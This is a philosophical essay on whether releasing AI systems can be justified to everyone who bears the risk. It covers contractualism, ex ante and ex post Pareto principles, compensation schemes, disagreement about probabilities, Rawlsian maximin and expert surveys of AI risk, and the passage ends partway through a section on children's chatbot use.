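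Even when a risk has an expected benefit for each person who bears it, they may object to it on other grounds. Endörfer imagines a principle that lets people aim a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at strangers' legs and pull the trigger, as long as they fully compensate anyone they injure. People could reject this principle because of how it treats them, even if they lost nothing overall. Under contractualism, people can object to conduct because it is unfair or threatens their autonomy, as well as because it harms them.

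Justifying a risk to each person who bears it matters when a developer decides on other people's behalf. Suppose a principle let any company release a model once the company calculated that everyone would gain in expectation. People at risk could object that the company profits from a favourable estimate and that they have no say. Requiring an independent assessment and a public decision would burden the company much less than an unchecked mistake could burden the people at risk. The company's own calculation should therefore not be enough to permit release, even if it turns out to be correct.

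General principles also cover more than one release. If each of 30 releases gave every group an independent 1% risk of harm, each group would have about a 26% chance of being harmed at least once. The benefits would add up too, but assessing only one release would leave out both totals.

Requiring everyone's actual consent would go too far, since anyone could then block any technology. Morgan-Knapp discusses a less demanding condition from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Under it, people exposed to a risk should benefit from the social practice that creates it, and should have as much influence over their exposure as everyone in their position could have without losing those benefits. Morgan-Knapp finds this too vague and too restrictive, partly because some people gain nothing even from whole sectors such as transport. But Hansson's point about influence explains why a good expected outcome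 does not by itself give a company the authority to decide.

### Compensating the victim

If the 99 spared groups in case A contribute equally to the 40 units needed to restore the victim to 50, each gives up 40/99, or about 0.4, and ends up at 59.6. The victim is then no worse off than without the release, while every other group would lose 9.6 under a ban, so an ex post contractualist can approve the release. A transfer of 30.3 units would reduce the victim's loss to 9.7, equal to each other group's remaining gain. But the victim could reject that arrangement in favour of full compensation, which would take only another 0.1 from each of the others.

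Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims are owed such payments. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. One policy pays $500,000 to anyone injured, which is enough to make up for the harm. Another pays 50 cents in advance to everyone under a flight path and nothing more to those injured. At a risk of one in a million, both policies are worth 50 cents to each person in expectation, so someone indifferent to risk has no ex ante reason to reject the second. If the advance payment were a dollar, everyone should prefer the second policy. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he is owed nothing more.

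The same problem arises in case A. With full compensation, each group expects 0.99 × 59.6 + 0.01 × 50, or about 59.5, just as it does without compensation. If half of every transfer were lost, compensation would lower each group's expectation to 59.1. Ex ante contractualists would then have a reason to oppose compensation.

People who fear injury or dislike risk may prefer a large payment if an accident happens. Endörfer replies that a big enough payment in advance would change their minds. He also considers whether others have a duty to help Jeb after the accident. If this duty only requires emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it requires help worth $500,000, ex post contractualists can also permit air travel, and the ex ante view is then no more permissive than theirs.

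The second half of this dilemma is less damaging than the first. For James, the ex ante question after an accident is what people can reasonably expect others to do from then on. Refusing to pay Jeb is a new decision that would impose a large loss on him to spare many other people a tiny one, so an ex ante contractualist can require full payment. The view would lose its advantage over ex post contractualism only for harms that payment can repair.

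A person cannot be fully compensated for their own death. Endörfer uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, on which full compensation leaves a person no worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the level of 10 in case A represents an early death, the victim stays at 10 even if the other groups give up all their gains. Money may help the victim's family, but it does not remove the victim's own complaint.

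Endörfer accepts that ex post contractualism forbids many activities that foreseeably kill people, but he makes an exception for those that prevent more deaths than they cause. If speeding ambulances will kill one person and save two, the second person saved can break the tie between the other two people's claims. By the same reasoning, deploying an AI system that will foreseeably kill some people might be justifiable if its medical uses will save more, but not if its only benefit is cheaper services.

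Payment in advance can still improve the prospects of people who might die. In case C at p = 30%, the known group expects to lose 5. The other 99 groups could offset that loss by paying about 0.05 each before the release. For a non-fatal harm, they could instead promise the group about 16.7 units if the harm occurs. Either arrangement would satisfy Morgan-Knapp's condition, although the promise would raise the harmed group only from 10 to 26.7.

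Morgan-Knapp, who writes mainly about environmental risks such as gas drilling, also considers how the law could guarantee these transfers. Negligence claims are not enough, because a careful company can still cause harm. Strict liability makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault, but the company may be insolvent or have moved its risky work into a separate business. Regulators could therefore require companies to pay into a victims' fund in advance, or to buy bonds that cover the worst case, with any unclaimed money refunded later.

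Proposals for AI use similar tools. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability and compulsory insurance for developers of advanced AI. He also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, because a developer could never pay for the catastrophe. These damages would discourage recklessness, but they would not compensate the people who died in a later disaster. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, does not require victims to prove negligence, but they must still show that the product was defective. The directive may therefore not help people harmed by a system that meets the legal standard of safety.

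All these schemes need someone who can pay compensation. The spared groups can easily do so in case A. In case B, if the harm occurs, returning everyone to 50 would take 4,000 units, and no group has anything to spare. Liability and insurance therefore work best for the pattern of harm that ex post contractualism forbids unless the victims are compensated, and worst for a shared disaster that it may permit because the probability is low.

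## Who counts as better off when the victims belong to a known group

Advance payments can turn expected losers into expected winners, but someone must first identify the expected losers. A developer who claims that every affected person is better off in expectation has chosen a way of describing those people, and the philosopher Anna Mahtani argues that this choice can determine whether the claim is true.

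### The same people under different names

Mahtani first made the argument in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017). The argument builds on a puzzle from the logician Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called an object in the evening sky Hesperus and an object in the morning sky Phosphorus, without knowing that both were the planet Venus. A Greek could rationally be sure that Hesperus was in a certain place and doubt that Phosphorus was there. The probabilities we assign to facts about an object or person can therefore depend on which name we use.

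Mahtani (2020), in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, imagines a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. Reception tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are Alice and Belinda's surnames, but she thinks Ms Smith is equally likely to be either woman. A full dose gives a patient a well-being of 10, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. Penelope can give the whole dose to Ms Smith or split it equally between the two patients.

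| Expected well-being | Whole dose to the first arrival | Split dose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

If Penelope thinks of her patients as Alice and Belinda, both have better prospects when the first arrival gets the whole dose. If she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, Ms Jones has worse prospects. Ex ante Pareto therefore gives different results for the same choice depending on which names she uses, and Mahtani concludes that the principle is incomplete without a rule for which names count.

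The same problem arises in case A. Groups 1 to 100 each expect 59.5 from release, but one of them is also "the group that will be harmed", and under that description it expects 10.

Mahtani argues that Ms Smith's prospects can be uncertain too, so the difference between her prospects and Alice's is not the familiar one between outcomes and chances. If the medicine might not work, Ms Smith expects slightly less than 10, which still differs from what Alice expects.

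### Which names count

Mahtani finds no principled way to allow only ordinary names. Suppose a tossed coin has rolled out of sight under a sofa. A decision-maker could use "Frank" for Chris if it landed heads and for Dom if it landed tails, and "Fred" for the other man. Frank is a real person, even though his name seems contrived. Someone who has looked under the sofa could show the decision-maker photographs of Frank and describe his life, until the decision-maker knew far more about Frank than about Chris.

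Mahtani also rejects choosing the names that reflect people's most relevant characteristics, because deciding what is relevant is a moral choice. The principle was attractive because it seemed to require only concern for each person's prospects.

She therefore considers every set of names for which the decision-maker knows that each person has exactly one name. On the subvaluationist reading, a policy is better for everyone if it passes the Pareto test under at least one of these sets. On the supervaluationist reading, it must pass under all of them.

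Mahtani argues that the subvaluationist reading collapses into a form of utilitarianism. Suppose six people, A to F, expect 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 from a policy, and someone has rolled a die out of sight. We can invent a name that refers to A if the die shows 1, to B if it shows 2, and so on, and five more names that rotate through the people in the same way. Each name has an equal chance of referring to each person, so each has an expectation of 12/6 = 2. Any policy with a higher total raises the expectation of all six names, so it counts as better for everyone. The method needs some unrelated uncertainty with as many equally likely possibilities as there are people, which Mahtani thinks is nearly always available, for example in the order in which people cut their first tooth.

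On this reading, even a release certain to ruin one known group would count as benefiting everyone. In case C at p = 100%, the total is 5,950, so 100 shuffled names would each have an expectation of 59.5. The averaging is the same as in Harsanyi's equal-chance argument, but nobody has to imagine being someone else. Mahtani considers the reading uncharitable because only a committed utilitarian would accept it.

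She prefers the supervaluationist reading, which greatly weakens the objection to the veto in case A. Release no longer counts as better for everyone, because it is not better for "the group that will be harmed". It still counts as better for everyone in case B, where all groups have the same outcome and names make no difference. In the 100-group example, the least favourable name is "whichever group ends up worst off", and its expectation is that of the bottom rank. Since every group is at 50 without release, the supervaluationist test gives the same verdicts as ex post leximin.

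The reading also blocks the first step of the two-person proof of Harsanyi's theorem. That step treats a joint toss and a split toss as equally good for Ann and for Bob. But "the person the coin favours" is certain to get the middling outcome under the split toss, and has only a 50% chance of it under the joint toss. Mahtani's revision helps ordinary prioritarians less, because their extra caution about risks that everyone shares violates the principle on either reading.

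The supervaluationist reading has a serious drawback, because it stops the principle from applying in cases where it seemed most convincing. In one of Mahtani's examples, Martha can have 4 for certain or a coin toss for 9 or 0, which raises her expectation to 4.5. Neil has 15 whatever happens. But a name could refer to Neil if Martha would win and to Martha if she would lose. The expectation for whoever bears that name is 7.5 with the gamble and 9.5 without it, so the gamble no longer counts as better for everyone, although it affects only Martha. Mahtani infers that egalitarians who reject such gambles do not really disagree with the principle, but one could equally infer that the reading is too weak.

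Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, makes a similar objection about fair lotteries. Suppose a split dose is almost useless, so it is better for both patients to toss a coin for the whole dose. Once we call the winner Ms Lucky and the loser Ms Unlucky, the coin toss is worse for Ms Unlucky, and the principle no longer supports it. Bovens thinks adding two names should not make this difference. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, agrees that her version of the principle is weaker than we would expect, but answers that we cannot keep the old one because it is incoherent.

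In *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025), Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue that the ex ante Pareto principle can be saved by a solution like the standard one to a similar puzzle in the logic of knowledge. They add that even if the puzzle remained unsolved, it would have only a limited effect on ethics and welfare economics.

There is also a practical reason to prefer some descriptions to others. Before a release, a description such as "people who take this medicine" can be used to warn, exclude or pay people, but "whoever will be harmed" can't, because nobody yet knows who that is. Preferring usable descriptions is a moral choice of the kind Mahtani wanted to avoid, but a regulator can make it openly and defend it.

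### How finely to divide the users

Usable descriptions can also conflict. Suppose a company plans to release an AI health adviser to a million people. Each is at 50 now and will rise to 60 if the advice is sound or fall to 10 if it causes a serious injury. The company expects 10,000 injuries, a risk of 1%, so it calculates an expected level of 59.5 for the average user.

Suppose also that 20,000 of the users take a blood thinner, and that the system often overlooks the drug's interactions with other medicines. These users will suffer 6,000 of the injuries.

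| Users | Number | Expected injuries | Risk | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users together | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 59.5 |
| Taking the drug | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% | 45 |
| Not taking the drug | 980,000 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 59.8 |

If the company treats all users alike, the lowest expectation is 59.5 and ex ante leximin accepts the release. If it separates users by whether they take the drug, the lowest expectation is 45 and the rule rejects the release. The system and the expected number of injuries are the same in both calculations.

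Dividing a group can never raise the lowest expectation, because the whole group's expectation is the average of its parts' expectations. But a finer division can show that a narrower precaution is enough. Suppose half the people on the drug are over 75, and they suffer 5,500 of the 6,000 injuries. Their expectation is 32.5, and the younger half's is 57.5. The company could then exclude only the older patients.

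The process needs a stopping point. If the company could divide users until the 10,000 future victims formed their own group, they would each expect 10, and ex ante leximin would reject the release for the same reason as ex post leximin. The gap between the two views therefore depends partly on how much the company knows about its users.

If ex post leximin ranks individual people, it rules out this release however the company groups the users, because some of them are almost certain to end up at 10. It would still rule out the release if the company excluded everyone on the drug, since about 4,000 other people would be injured.

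### What a developer must find out

An average over users does not show that everyone gains, so the developer also needs to know whether benefits and risks differ between recognisable kinds of people, and whether the system affects people who never use it. Morgan-Knapp illustrates the last point with a personal example, in which someone whose land is too small to interest gas companies would earn nothing from nearby drilling but would still face risks to health and property, even if drilling benefited the region as a whole.

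Ordinary testing can miss a danger to a small group. Suppose doctors check the health adviser's recommendations for 200 randomly chosen users before anyone acts on them. They should expect to find about two dangerous errors, and only about four of the users will be on the drug. The company could easily conclude that everyone faces a 1% risk. It would learn more by testing people on the drug separately. If their risk were 20% or more, the level at which they stop gaining, checking 14 of them would have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous error. A company that tests hundreds of traits will find some that look dangerous by chance, so it should begin with traits it has some reason to suspect.

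If a deployment must be better for everyone in expectation, a developer may prefer not to find out whom it will harm. Kaplan, in *Emre Kaplan's quick takes*, asks whether this requirement rewards suppressing information. Suppose someone emits carbon dioxide and then pays to offset twice as much. Everyone seems to gain in expectation, although different people will die in different storms and droughts. A detailed climate model might show that the lower emissions will cause a severe drought in one Argentine village. The villagers could then object, so a policymaker who wanted to act permissibly would have had a reason to prevent anyone from building the model.

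Concern for equal chances can also encourage ignorance. Von Siemens (2024) shows in a theoretical model that people who dislike unequal expected payoffs may avoid learning how their behaviour might hurt others. This happens if they dislike inequality in general but care little about changes in the middle of the range. The model shows only that this motive could explain such avoidance, but Van der Weele and Figueroa (2026) note in *Inconvenient Truths* that earlier research has often found people reluctant to learn whether a profitable choice harms someone else.

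Whether users would want the company to check depends on what it can do with the answer. If it can exclude people on the drug, they stay at 50 and everyone else expects 59.8. A user about whom the company knows nothing then expects 59.6, compared with 59.5 if the company never checks, so every user described in this way gains from the check. But a company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot exclude anybody. If its only possible response is to cancel the release, the check would leave everyone at 50, and each user would seem better off if the company did not check.

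That calculation should not excuse the company, because it relies on ignorance the company has chosen to keep. People on the drug know they take it, and the company could find out that this matters. A better version of the ex ante view would assess people's prospects using the evidence a developer could obtain at reasonable cost, so that the developer could gain nothing by refusing to look. The company would not have to cancel the release either, since the other users could compensate people on the drug in advance for about 0.1 each.

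### Known, discoverable and unidentifiable groups

The meaning of "reasonable cost" depends on one's view of fairness. In case C, one of the 100 groups faces a 30% risk of harm, and we can vary who knows which group it is. If nobody knows, each group has a 1% chance of being the one at risk, so its chance of harm is 0.3% and its expected value is 59.85.

| Who can identify the group at risk | Ex ante leximin | Ex post leximin |
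|---|---|---|
| Everyone, already | Reject (45) | Reject (45) |
| The developer, after a check | Accept on present evidence (59.85); reject on obtainable evidence (45) | Reject (45) |
| Nobody | Accept (59.85) | Reject (45) |

When the group is already known, the two rules agree, and the developer must protect or compensate it before claiming that everyone gains.

When a check could identify the group, the developer could exclude it and release the system to the others. The release would then be acceptable under ex post leximin, because the excluded group would stay at 50 and the rest would reach 60. The check would be justified even if it reduced each of the other groups' gains by almost 10 units, since the alternative is to hold the system back. Ex ante leximin applied to present evidence gives a much weaker reason to check. Checking and excluding would raise each group's expectation only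 from 59.85 to 59.9, so the check would be worthwhile only if it reduced each group's expectation by less than 0.05. But the check prevents an expected loss of 5 when judged by the prospects of the group it would identify. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle of full information also supports checking when the answer is easy to obtain.

The ex ante view is strongest when nobody could identify the group. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody. The argument is that we may act in one person's expected interests when dealing with that person alone, and many such dealings can add up to dealing with a whole group. This reasoning suits an AI health adviser whose users bear only the risks of their own use. It is less convincing when one group's use of a system endangers another, because the developer then cannot divide the release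 into separate decisions that each affect only one group.

Mahtani's problem remains here. "The group at risk" refers to one of the 100 groups even if nobody can find out which, and under that description the group expects 45. On her supervaluationist reading, it is therefore false that everyone gains from the release, even though every group expects to gain when described by its number.

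## When people disagree about the probabilities

Every calculation of expected well-being so far has used one set of probabilities that everyone shares. That is reasonable for a coin toss, but two people who study the same test results for a new AI system may estimate very different chances of serious harm. "Everyone gains in expectation" can then mean either that each person gains by their own estimate or that there is some single estimate by which they all gain. If everyone wants a release, we can infer only the first.

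### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbour. An international organisation will build the bridge if the people agree. One group dislikes the country's traditional way of life and wants the bridge because it expects an influx of people and products to end that way of life. Another group values the traditional way of life and wants the bridge because it expects a little more convenience and no such influx. Mongin calls their agreement spurious. A person's reasons for a choice are their probabilities and their values, and these two groups have opposite ones. Their agreement therefore gives the organisation no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

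Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give a starker example, a duel, in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Fighting is worthwhile for either man only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both want to fight because each thinks his own chance is at least 85%.

The same thing could happen with an AI release. Suppose a system will take over most of the work of either accountants or lawyers and make the other profession more productive. Both professions are at 50 now. The one that loses its work will fall to 10, and the other will rise to 60. Each profession is 90% sure that the other will lose its work, so each expects 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55, and both want the release.

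Let p be the probability that the accountants lose. The accountants expect 60 − 50p, which is above 50 only if p is below 20%. The lawyers expect 10 + 50p, which is above 50 only if p is above 80%. The two professions therefore can't both be right to expect more than 50. Whatever p is, their expected levels add up to 70, compared with 100 if nobody releases the system.

In Case A, by contrast, each of the 100 groups would want the release whether or not it was overconfident. If a group put its own risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would expect 59.95 instead of 59.5.

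Mongin thinks agreement can be spurious even without uncertainty. Everyone might know that the bridge will end the old way of life and help the poor, but some people want only the first effect and others only the second. This example is less convincing, because both groups will get a result they prefer, whereas either the accountants or the lawyers will be disappointed. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, treat differences in taste separately from differences in belief for this reason. Two people can swap an apple for a banana without either being wrong about which they like better, but if they bet against each other on the price of oil, they cannot both have the right probability.

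### Why differing beliefs are hard to combine

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people share the same probabilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) dropped this assumption and studied a planner who maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference. They showed that if people differ in both their probabilities and their values, the planner must copy one person's probabilities or one person's values. Under the stronger form of the Pareto principle, which also covers indifference, no ranking satisfies both requirements.

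In *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, Hayashi and Lombardi (2016) illustrate the difficulty with two people who disagree about the weather. If Amy expects sun and Bob expects rain, both will like a plan that gives Amy more when it is sunny and Bob more when it rains. A planner who follows their preferences must give Amy more weight when it is sunny and Bob more weight when it rains. But standard expected-utility theory requires the value of an outcome to be the same in any weather.

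Combining people's preferences is not much easier when they admit some doubt about the probabilities. Suppose each person accepts a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it is better throughout that range. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that the planner's range must lie inside the range of each person whose preferences count. If the individual ranges have no probability in common, the planner has to ignore at least one person's preferences.

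Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlapping ranges are not enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. If two advisers both put the risk of a disaster between 1% and 5%, but one thinks 2% most plausible and the other 3%, the planner must still ignore one of them. The theorem assumes that, for each person, there are two outcomes that differ only for that person. It also requires the planner to respect every unanimous preference, including spurious ones, and this seems the best requirement to give up.

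### Weaker Pareto principles

One option is for a planner to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree on all the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler prove that the planner's values must then be a weighted sum of individuals' values, and the planner's probabilities a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the planner would put the accountants' risk at 50%, halfway between 10% and 90%. At that probability, the expected value for each profession is 35, so the planner would reject the release even though both professions want it.

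Averaging can fail when people have different information. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. Someone who drew a white ball will assume that the other person probably drew a black one, which would make the total odd. If both people answer that an even total is unlikely, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

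Two teams testing an AI system could underestimate its risk if each found a different one of two faults that are dangerous only in combination. Both teams might report a low risk, and the average of their estimates would also be low. They would need to share their findings as well as their estimates.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, separate what society should believe from how it should weigh people's interests. Their Pareto principle applies only to events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as the value of a distant decimal digit of an unknown number. It implies that society should maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, but society can choose its probabilities by other methods.

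The no-betting principle of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler keeps more of the original idea. Under this principle, an option is an improvement if everyone affected prefers it by their own estimate and there is also some single probability at which they would all expect to gain. Useful cooperation between people who disagree can meet both conditions. For example, a founder who gives her company a 90% chance of success can accept money from an investor who gives it 30%, because both would still want the deal if they agreed on 90%. The accountants' and lawyers' agreement, however, does not count as an improvement under this principle.

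The shared probability can be one that nobody holds, since everybody may be mistaken. This makes the test quite easy to pass. Suppose the exposed group in case C puts its risk at 5%, while everyone else puts it at 30%. The group expects 57.5 by its own estimate, so it wants the release, and everybody would gain at 5%. *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, by Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, gives a stricter principle that requires each person to gain under everyone's estimates, not just their own. The release fails this test because the exposed group expects only 45 by the others' estimate.

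| | Each gains by their own estimate | All gain by some shared estimate | All gain by every person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and lawyers | Yes | No | No |
| Case A, each group puts its own risk at 0.1% and divides the rest equally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case C, exposed group estimates 5%, others 30% | Yes | Yes | No |

The stricter test suits a regulator who cannot tell whose estimate is best, but it lets one person with an extreme view block the endorsement of a risk that would fall on somebody else.

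### Rawls's conditions for maximin

Sometimes nobody has a well-supported probability. Arrow described the question of whether probabilities can express every uncertainty as a "recurrent and unresolved controversy".

Rawls thought it rational to follow maximin under three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* sets out:

- There is little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
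- The cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum, and people care relatively little about getting more than that.
- Every other option has a possible outcome that people could not accept.

Rawls later said that the lack of probabilities played only a minor role in his argument for maximin. Maximin could therefore be reasonable even when people know something about the odds, provided that the cautious option guarantees a good enough outcome and the alternatives risk an unacceptable one. He also emphasised that people in the original position make a single choice that they cannot revise.

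Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using probabilities, and he gave an example. Suppose someone offers you either $100 if a candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. Both bets are free, so refusing both would be irrational. Whichever you choose, you are treating that result as at least 50% likely. He argued that, by the same reasoning, following maximin amounts to treating the worst outcome as almost certain.

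This conclusion is too strong for a single decision. In case C, anyone who thinks the known group's risk is above 20% has reason to refuse the release on that group's behalf, and 20% is far from certainty. The implied probability approaches one only if the person would refuse no matter how large the benefits were.

People's choices also do not always fit a single probability. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (Peres 2021) discusses a version of Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. One urn contains 51 red and 49 white balls, and another contains 100 red and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people choose the first urn when drawing a red ball wins a prize, and choose it again when drawing a white ball wins. The first choice implies they believe more than 49% of the balls in the other urn are white, and the second implies they believe fewer than 49% are. Harsanyi would regard this as irrational. But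 these people are avoiding an unknown risk in both choices, and overestimating the probability of one bad outcome cannot explain that.

### Does an AI release meet these conditions?

A developer can measure how often a system makes common errors, so maximin is a poor guide to those risks. Reliable probabilities are much harder to get for an unprecedented catastrophe, especially if it depends on how attackers or other AI systems respond.

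It is less clear that holding back guarantees an acceptable minimum. In the 100-group example, everyone stays at 50 by assumption. That might be acceptable if the system would only make services cheaper for people who already live well. But if the system would help treat a fatal disease, some patients will die without it. Holding back also guarantees little if a competitor releases a similar system, or if people remain exposed to the same danger from existing systems.

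Most people would not accept the worst outcome of a release that could kill many people. But developers have options between full release and none. They might give access only to vetted users, or run the system on their own servers and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If one of these options has a tolerable worst outcome, the danger of full release is no reason under maximin to reject that option.

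Rawls's point about irrevocable choices matters most when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because it cannot recall every copy. A company that waits can usually release the model later. Peres also notes that society expects extra prudence from people who decide for others, as a developer does. The case for maximin is therefore strongest when a release is irreversible and potentially catastrophic, its benefits are modest, and holding back would keep people safe.

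### How far estimates of AI risk differ

Forecasts of extreme AI harm have varied widely, even among people who study the subject. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among forecasters with strong records and 3% among AI specialists. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years. The mean was higher, at 14.4%, because some respondents gave much larger figures.

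These forecasts predate today's strongest systems and concern AI development as a whole, so they do not give the risk of any particular release. But they help show when a disagreement of this size would matter. If everyone shares the same fate, as in case B, a gamble is worthwhile when its probability of harm is below gain ÷ (gain + loss). At a risk of 3%, the loss must be less than about 32 times the gain, and at 0.38%, less than about 262 times. Someone who thinks the loss is 100 times the gain would accept the gamble at the forecasters' median risk and refuse it at the specialists'.

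### Which verdicts survive a range of probabilities

Peres describes four rules for making a choice when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose we know nothing about the risk to the exposed group in case C and consider only that group's interests.

- Laplace's principle of insufficient reason gives every possibility the same probability. If the possibilities are "harm" and "no harm", the group expects 35, so we should hold back. If we instead list ten ways the release could go, only one of them harmful, the group expects 55 and we should release.
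- Wald's maximin rule compares the worst outcomes, 10 and 50, and holds back.
- Savage's minimax regret rule minimises the most we could lose by choosing wrongly. Release could leave the group 40 worse off than holding back, while holding back could cost it only 10, so we should hold back.
- Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. It favours release only if the best outcome has more than 80% of the weight.

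Usually we know enough to exclude some probabilities. A widely used rule is to calculate each option's expected value under every plausible probability and judge the option by the lowest result. Hayashi and Lombardi combine this rule with concern for the worse off. In their ex ante version, the planner finds each person's lowest expected well-being and then gives more weight to people who fare badly. In their ex post version, the planner assesses the distribution of well-being in each state and then takes the lowest expected value of those assessments.

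The table below gives the results for cases A and C when the worst-off have absolute priority. "Unsettled" means that some plausible probabilities favour release and others favour holding back.

| Plausible probabilities | Expected total | Ex ante leximin | Ex post leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no group's risk is above 2% | Accept (5,950) | Accept (59 to 59.5) | Reject (10) |
| A: nothing known about which group will be harmed | Accept (5,950) | Unsettled (10 to 59.5) | Reject (10) |
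| C: risk between 1% and 15% | Accept (5,992.5 to 5,999.5) | Accept (52.5 to 59.5) | Accept (52.5 to 59.5) |
| C: risk between 1% and 30% | Accept (5,985 to 5,999.5) | Unsettled (45 to 59.5) | Unsettled (45 to 59.5) |

The utilitarian verdict stays the same for every range, even if the known group in case C is certain to be harmed. The ex post veto in case A also holds, because it depends on being sure that some group will be harmed, not on which group it is. If the chance of any harm could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, the bottom rank's expected level would range from 57.5 to 10, and the ex post verdict would be unsettled.

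Ex ante leximin approves case A if there is good evidence that the harm will fall almost at random. If the groups' risks seem equal only because nobody knows anything about them, any one group might be certain to suffer the harm. A planner who judges by the lowest result would then assign every group an expected level of 10 and reject the release, as ex post leximin does. In case C, both leximin rules give a firm answer only if the whole range of probability estimates lies on one side of 20%.

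Much therefore depends on whose estimates count as plausible. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) derives a rule under which society considers only weighted averages of individuals' probabilities, so it can never be more pessimistic than its most pessimistic member. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes that society's range of probabilities must include any probability that everyone finds plausible, which prevents the range from becoming too narrow.

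A single pessimist can still block a release. If 99 experts put the risk in case C at 1% and one puts it at 30%, a planner who includes both figures and judges by the lowest expected value will decide against release. One alternative is to add an allowance to the expected value, which is larger the less plausible the probability is. At a risk of 30%, the known group's expected value is 45, so an allowance of more than 5 would stop that estimate from blocking the release.

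## Who gains from AI deployments and who bears the rare severe harms

The 100-group example assumes that a release benefits nearly everyone and that any severe harm falls on a few. Whether real AI systems fit this pattern is an empirical question, and there is much more evidence about the harms than about who benefits.

### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

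For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that organisations and governments take cost-effective measures against AI risks.

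| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance of catastrophe, extra measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18.0% | 11% |
| Developers or states racing one another | 16.6% | 7% |

Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of at least 10%. With extra measures, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%.

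These figures may be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The financial threshold is also fairly low, since $100 billion shared equally among 8 billion people is $12.50 each.

The probability of a catastrophe also does not measure how the losses would be distributed. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that kills a million people. If the victims could be anyone in the world, each person's risk of death is about 1 in 40,000. If they would all come from one region of 10 million people, each resident's risk is 2%. A benefit that easily justifies exposing each person to a 1 in 40,000 risk might not justify exposing them to a 2% risk.

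The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly every risk, the median was 4 or 5 for AI users and for "affected stakeholders", whom MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as those indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs. General-purpose AI developers typically scored 3 or 4. But on responsibility for dealing with the risks, developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, mostly scored 4 or 5, while affected stakeholders scored 2 or 3.

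Nearly everybody is a user or an affected stakeholder, so this result does not identify a small exposed group like the one in case C. The experts rated harms but not benefits, so the most vulnerable people may still gain overall. But a company that collects the revenue and bears less of the harm may accept a risk that its users would refuse, so its willingness to release a system is weak evidence that its users gain.

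### Children and people in crisis

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Many are young. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots.

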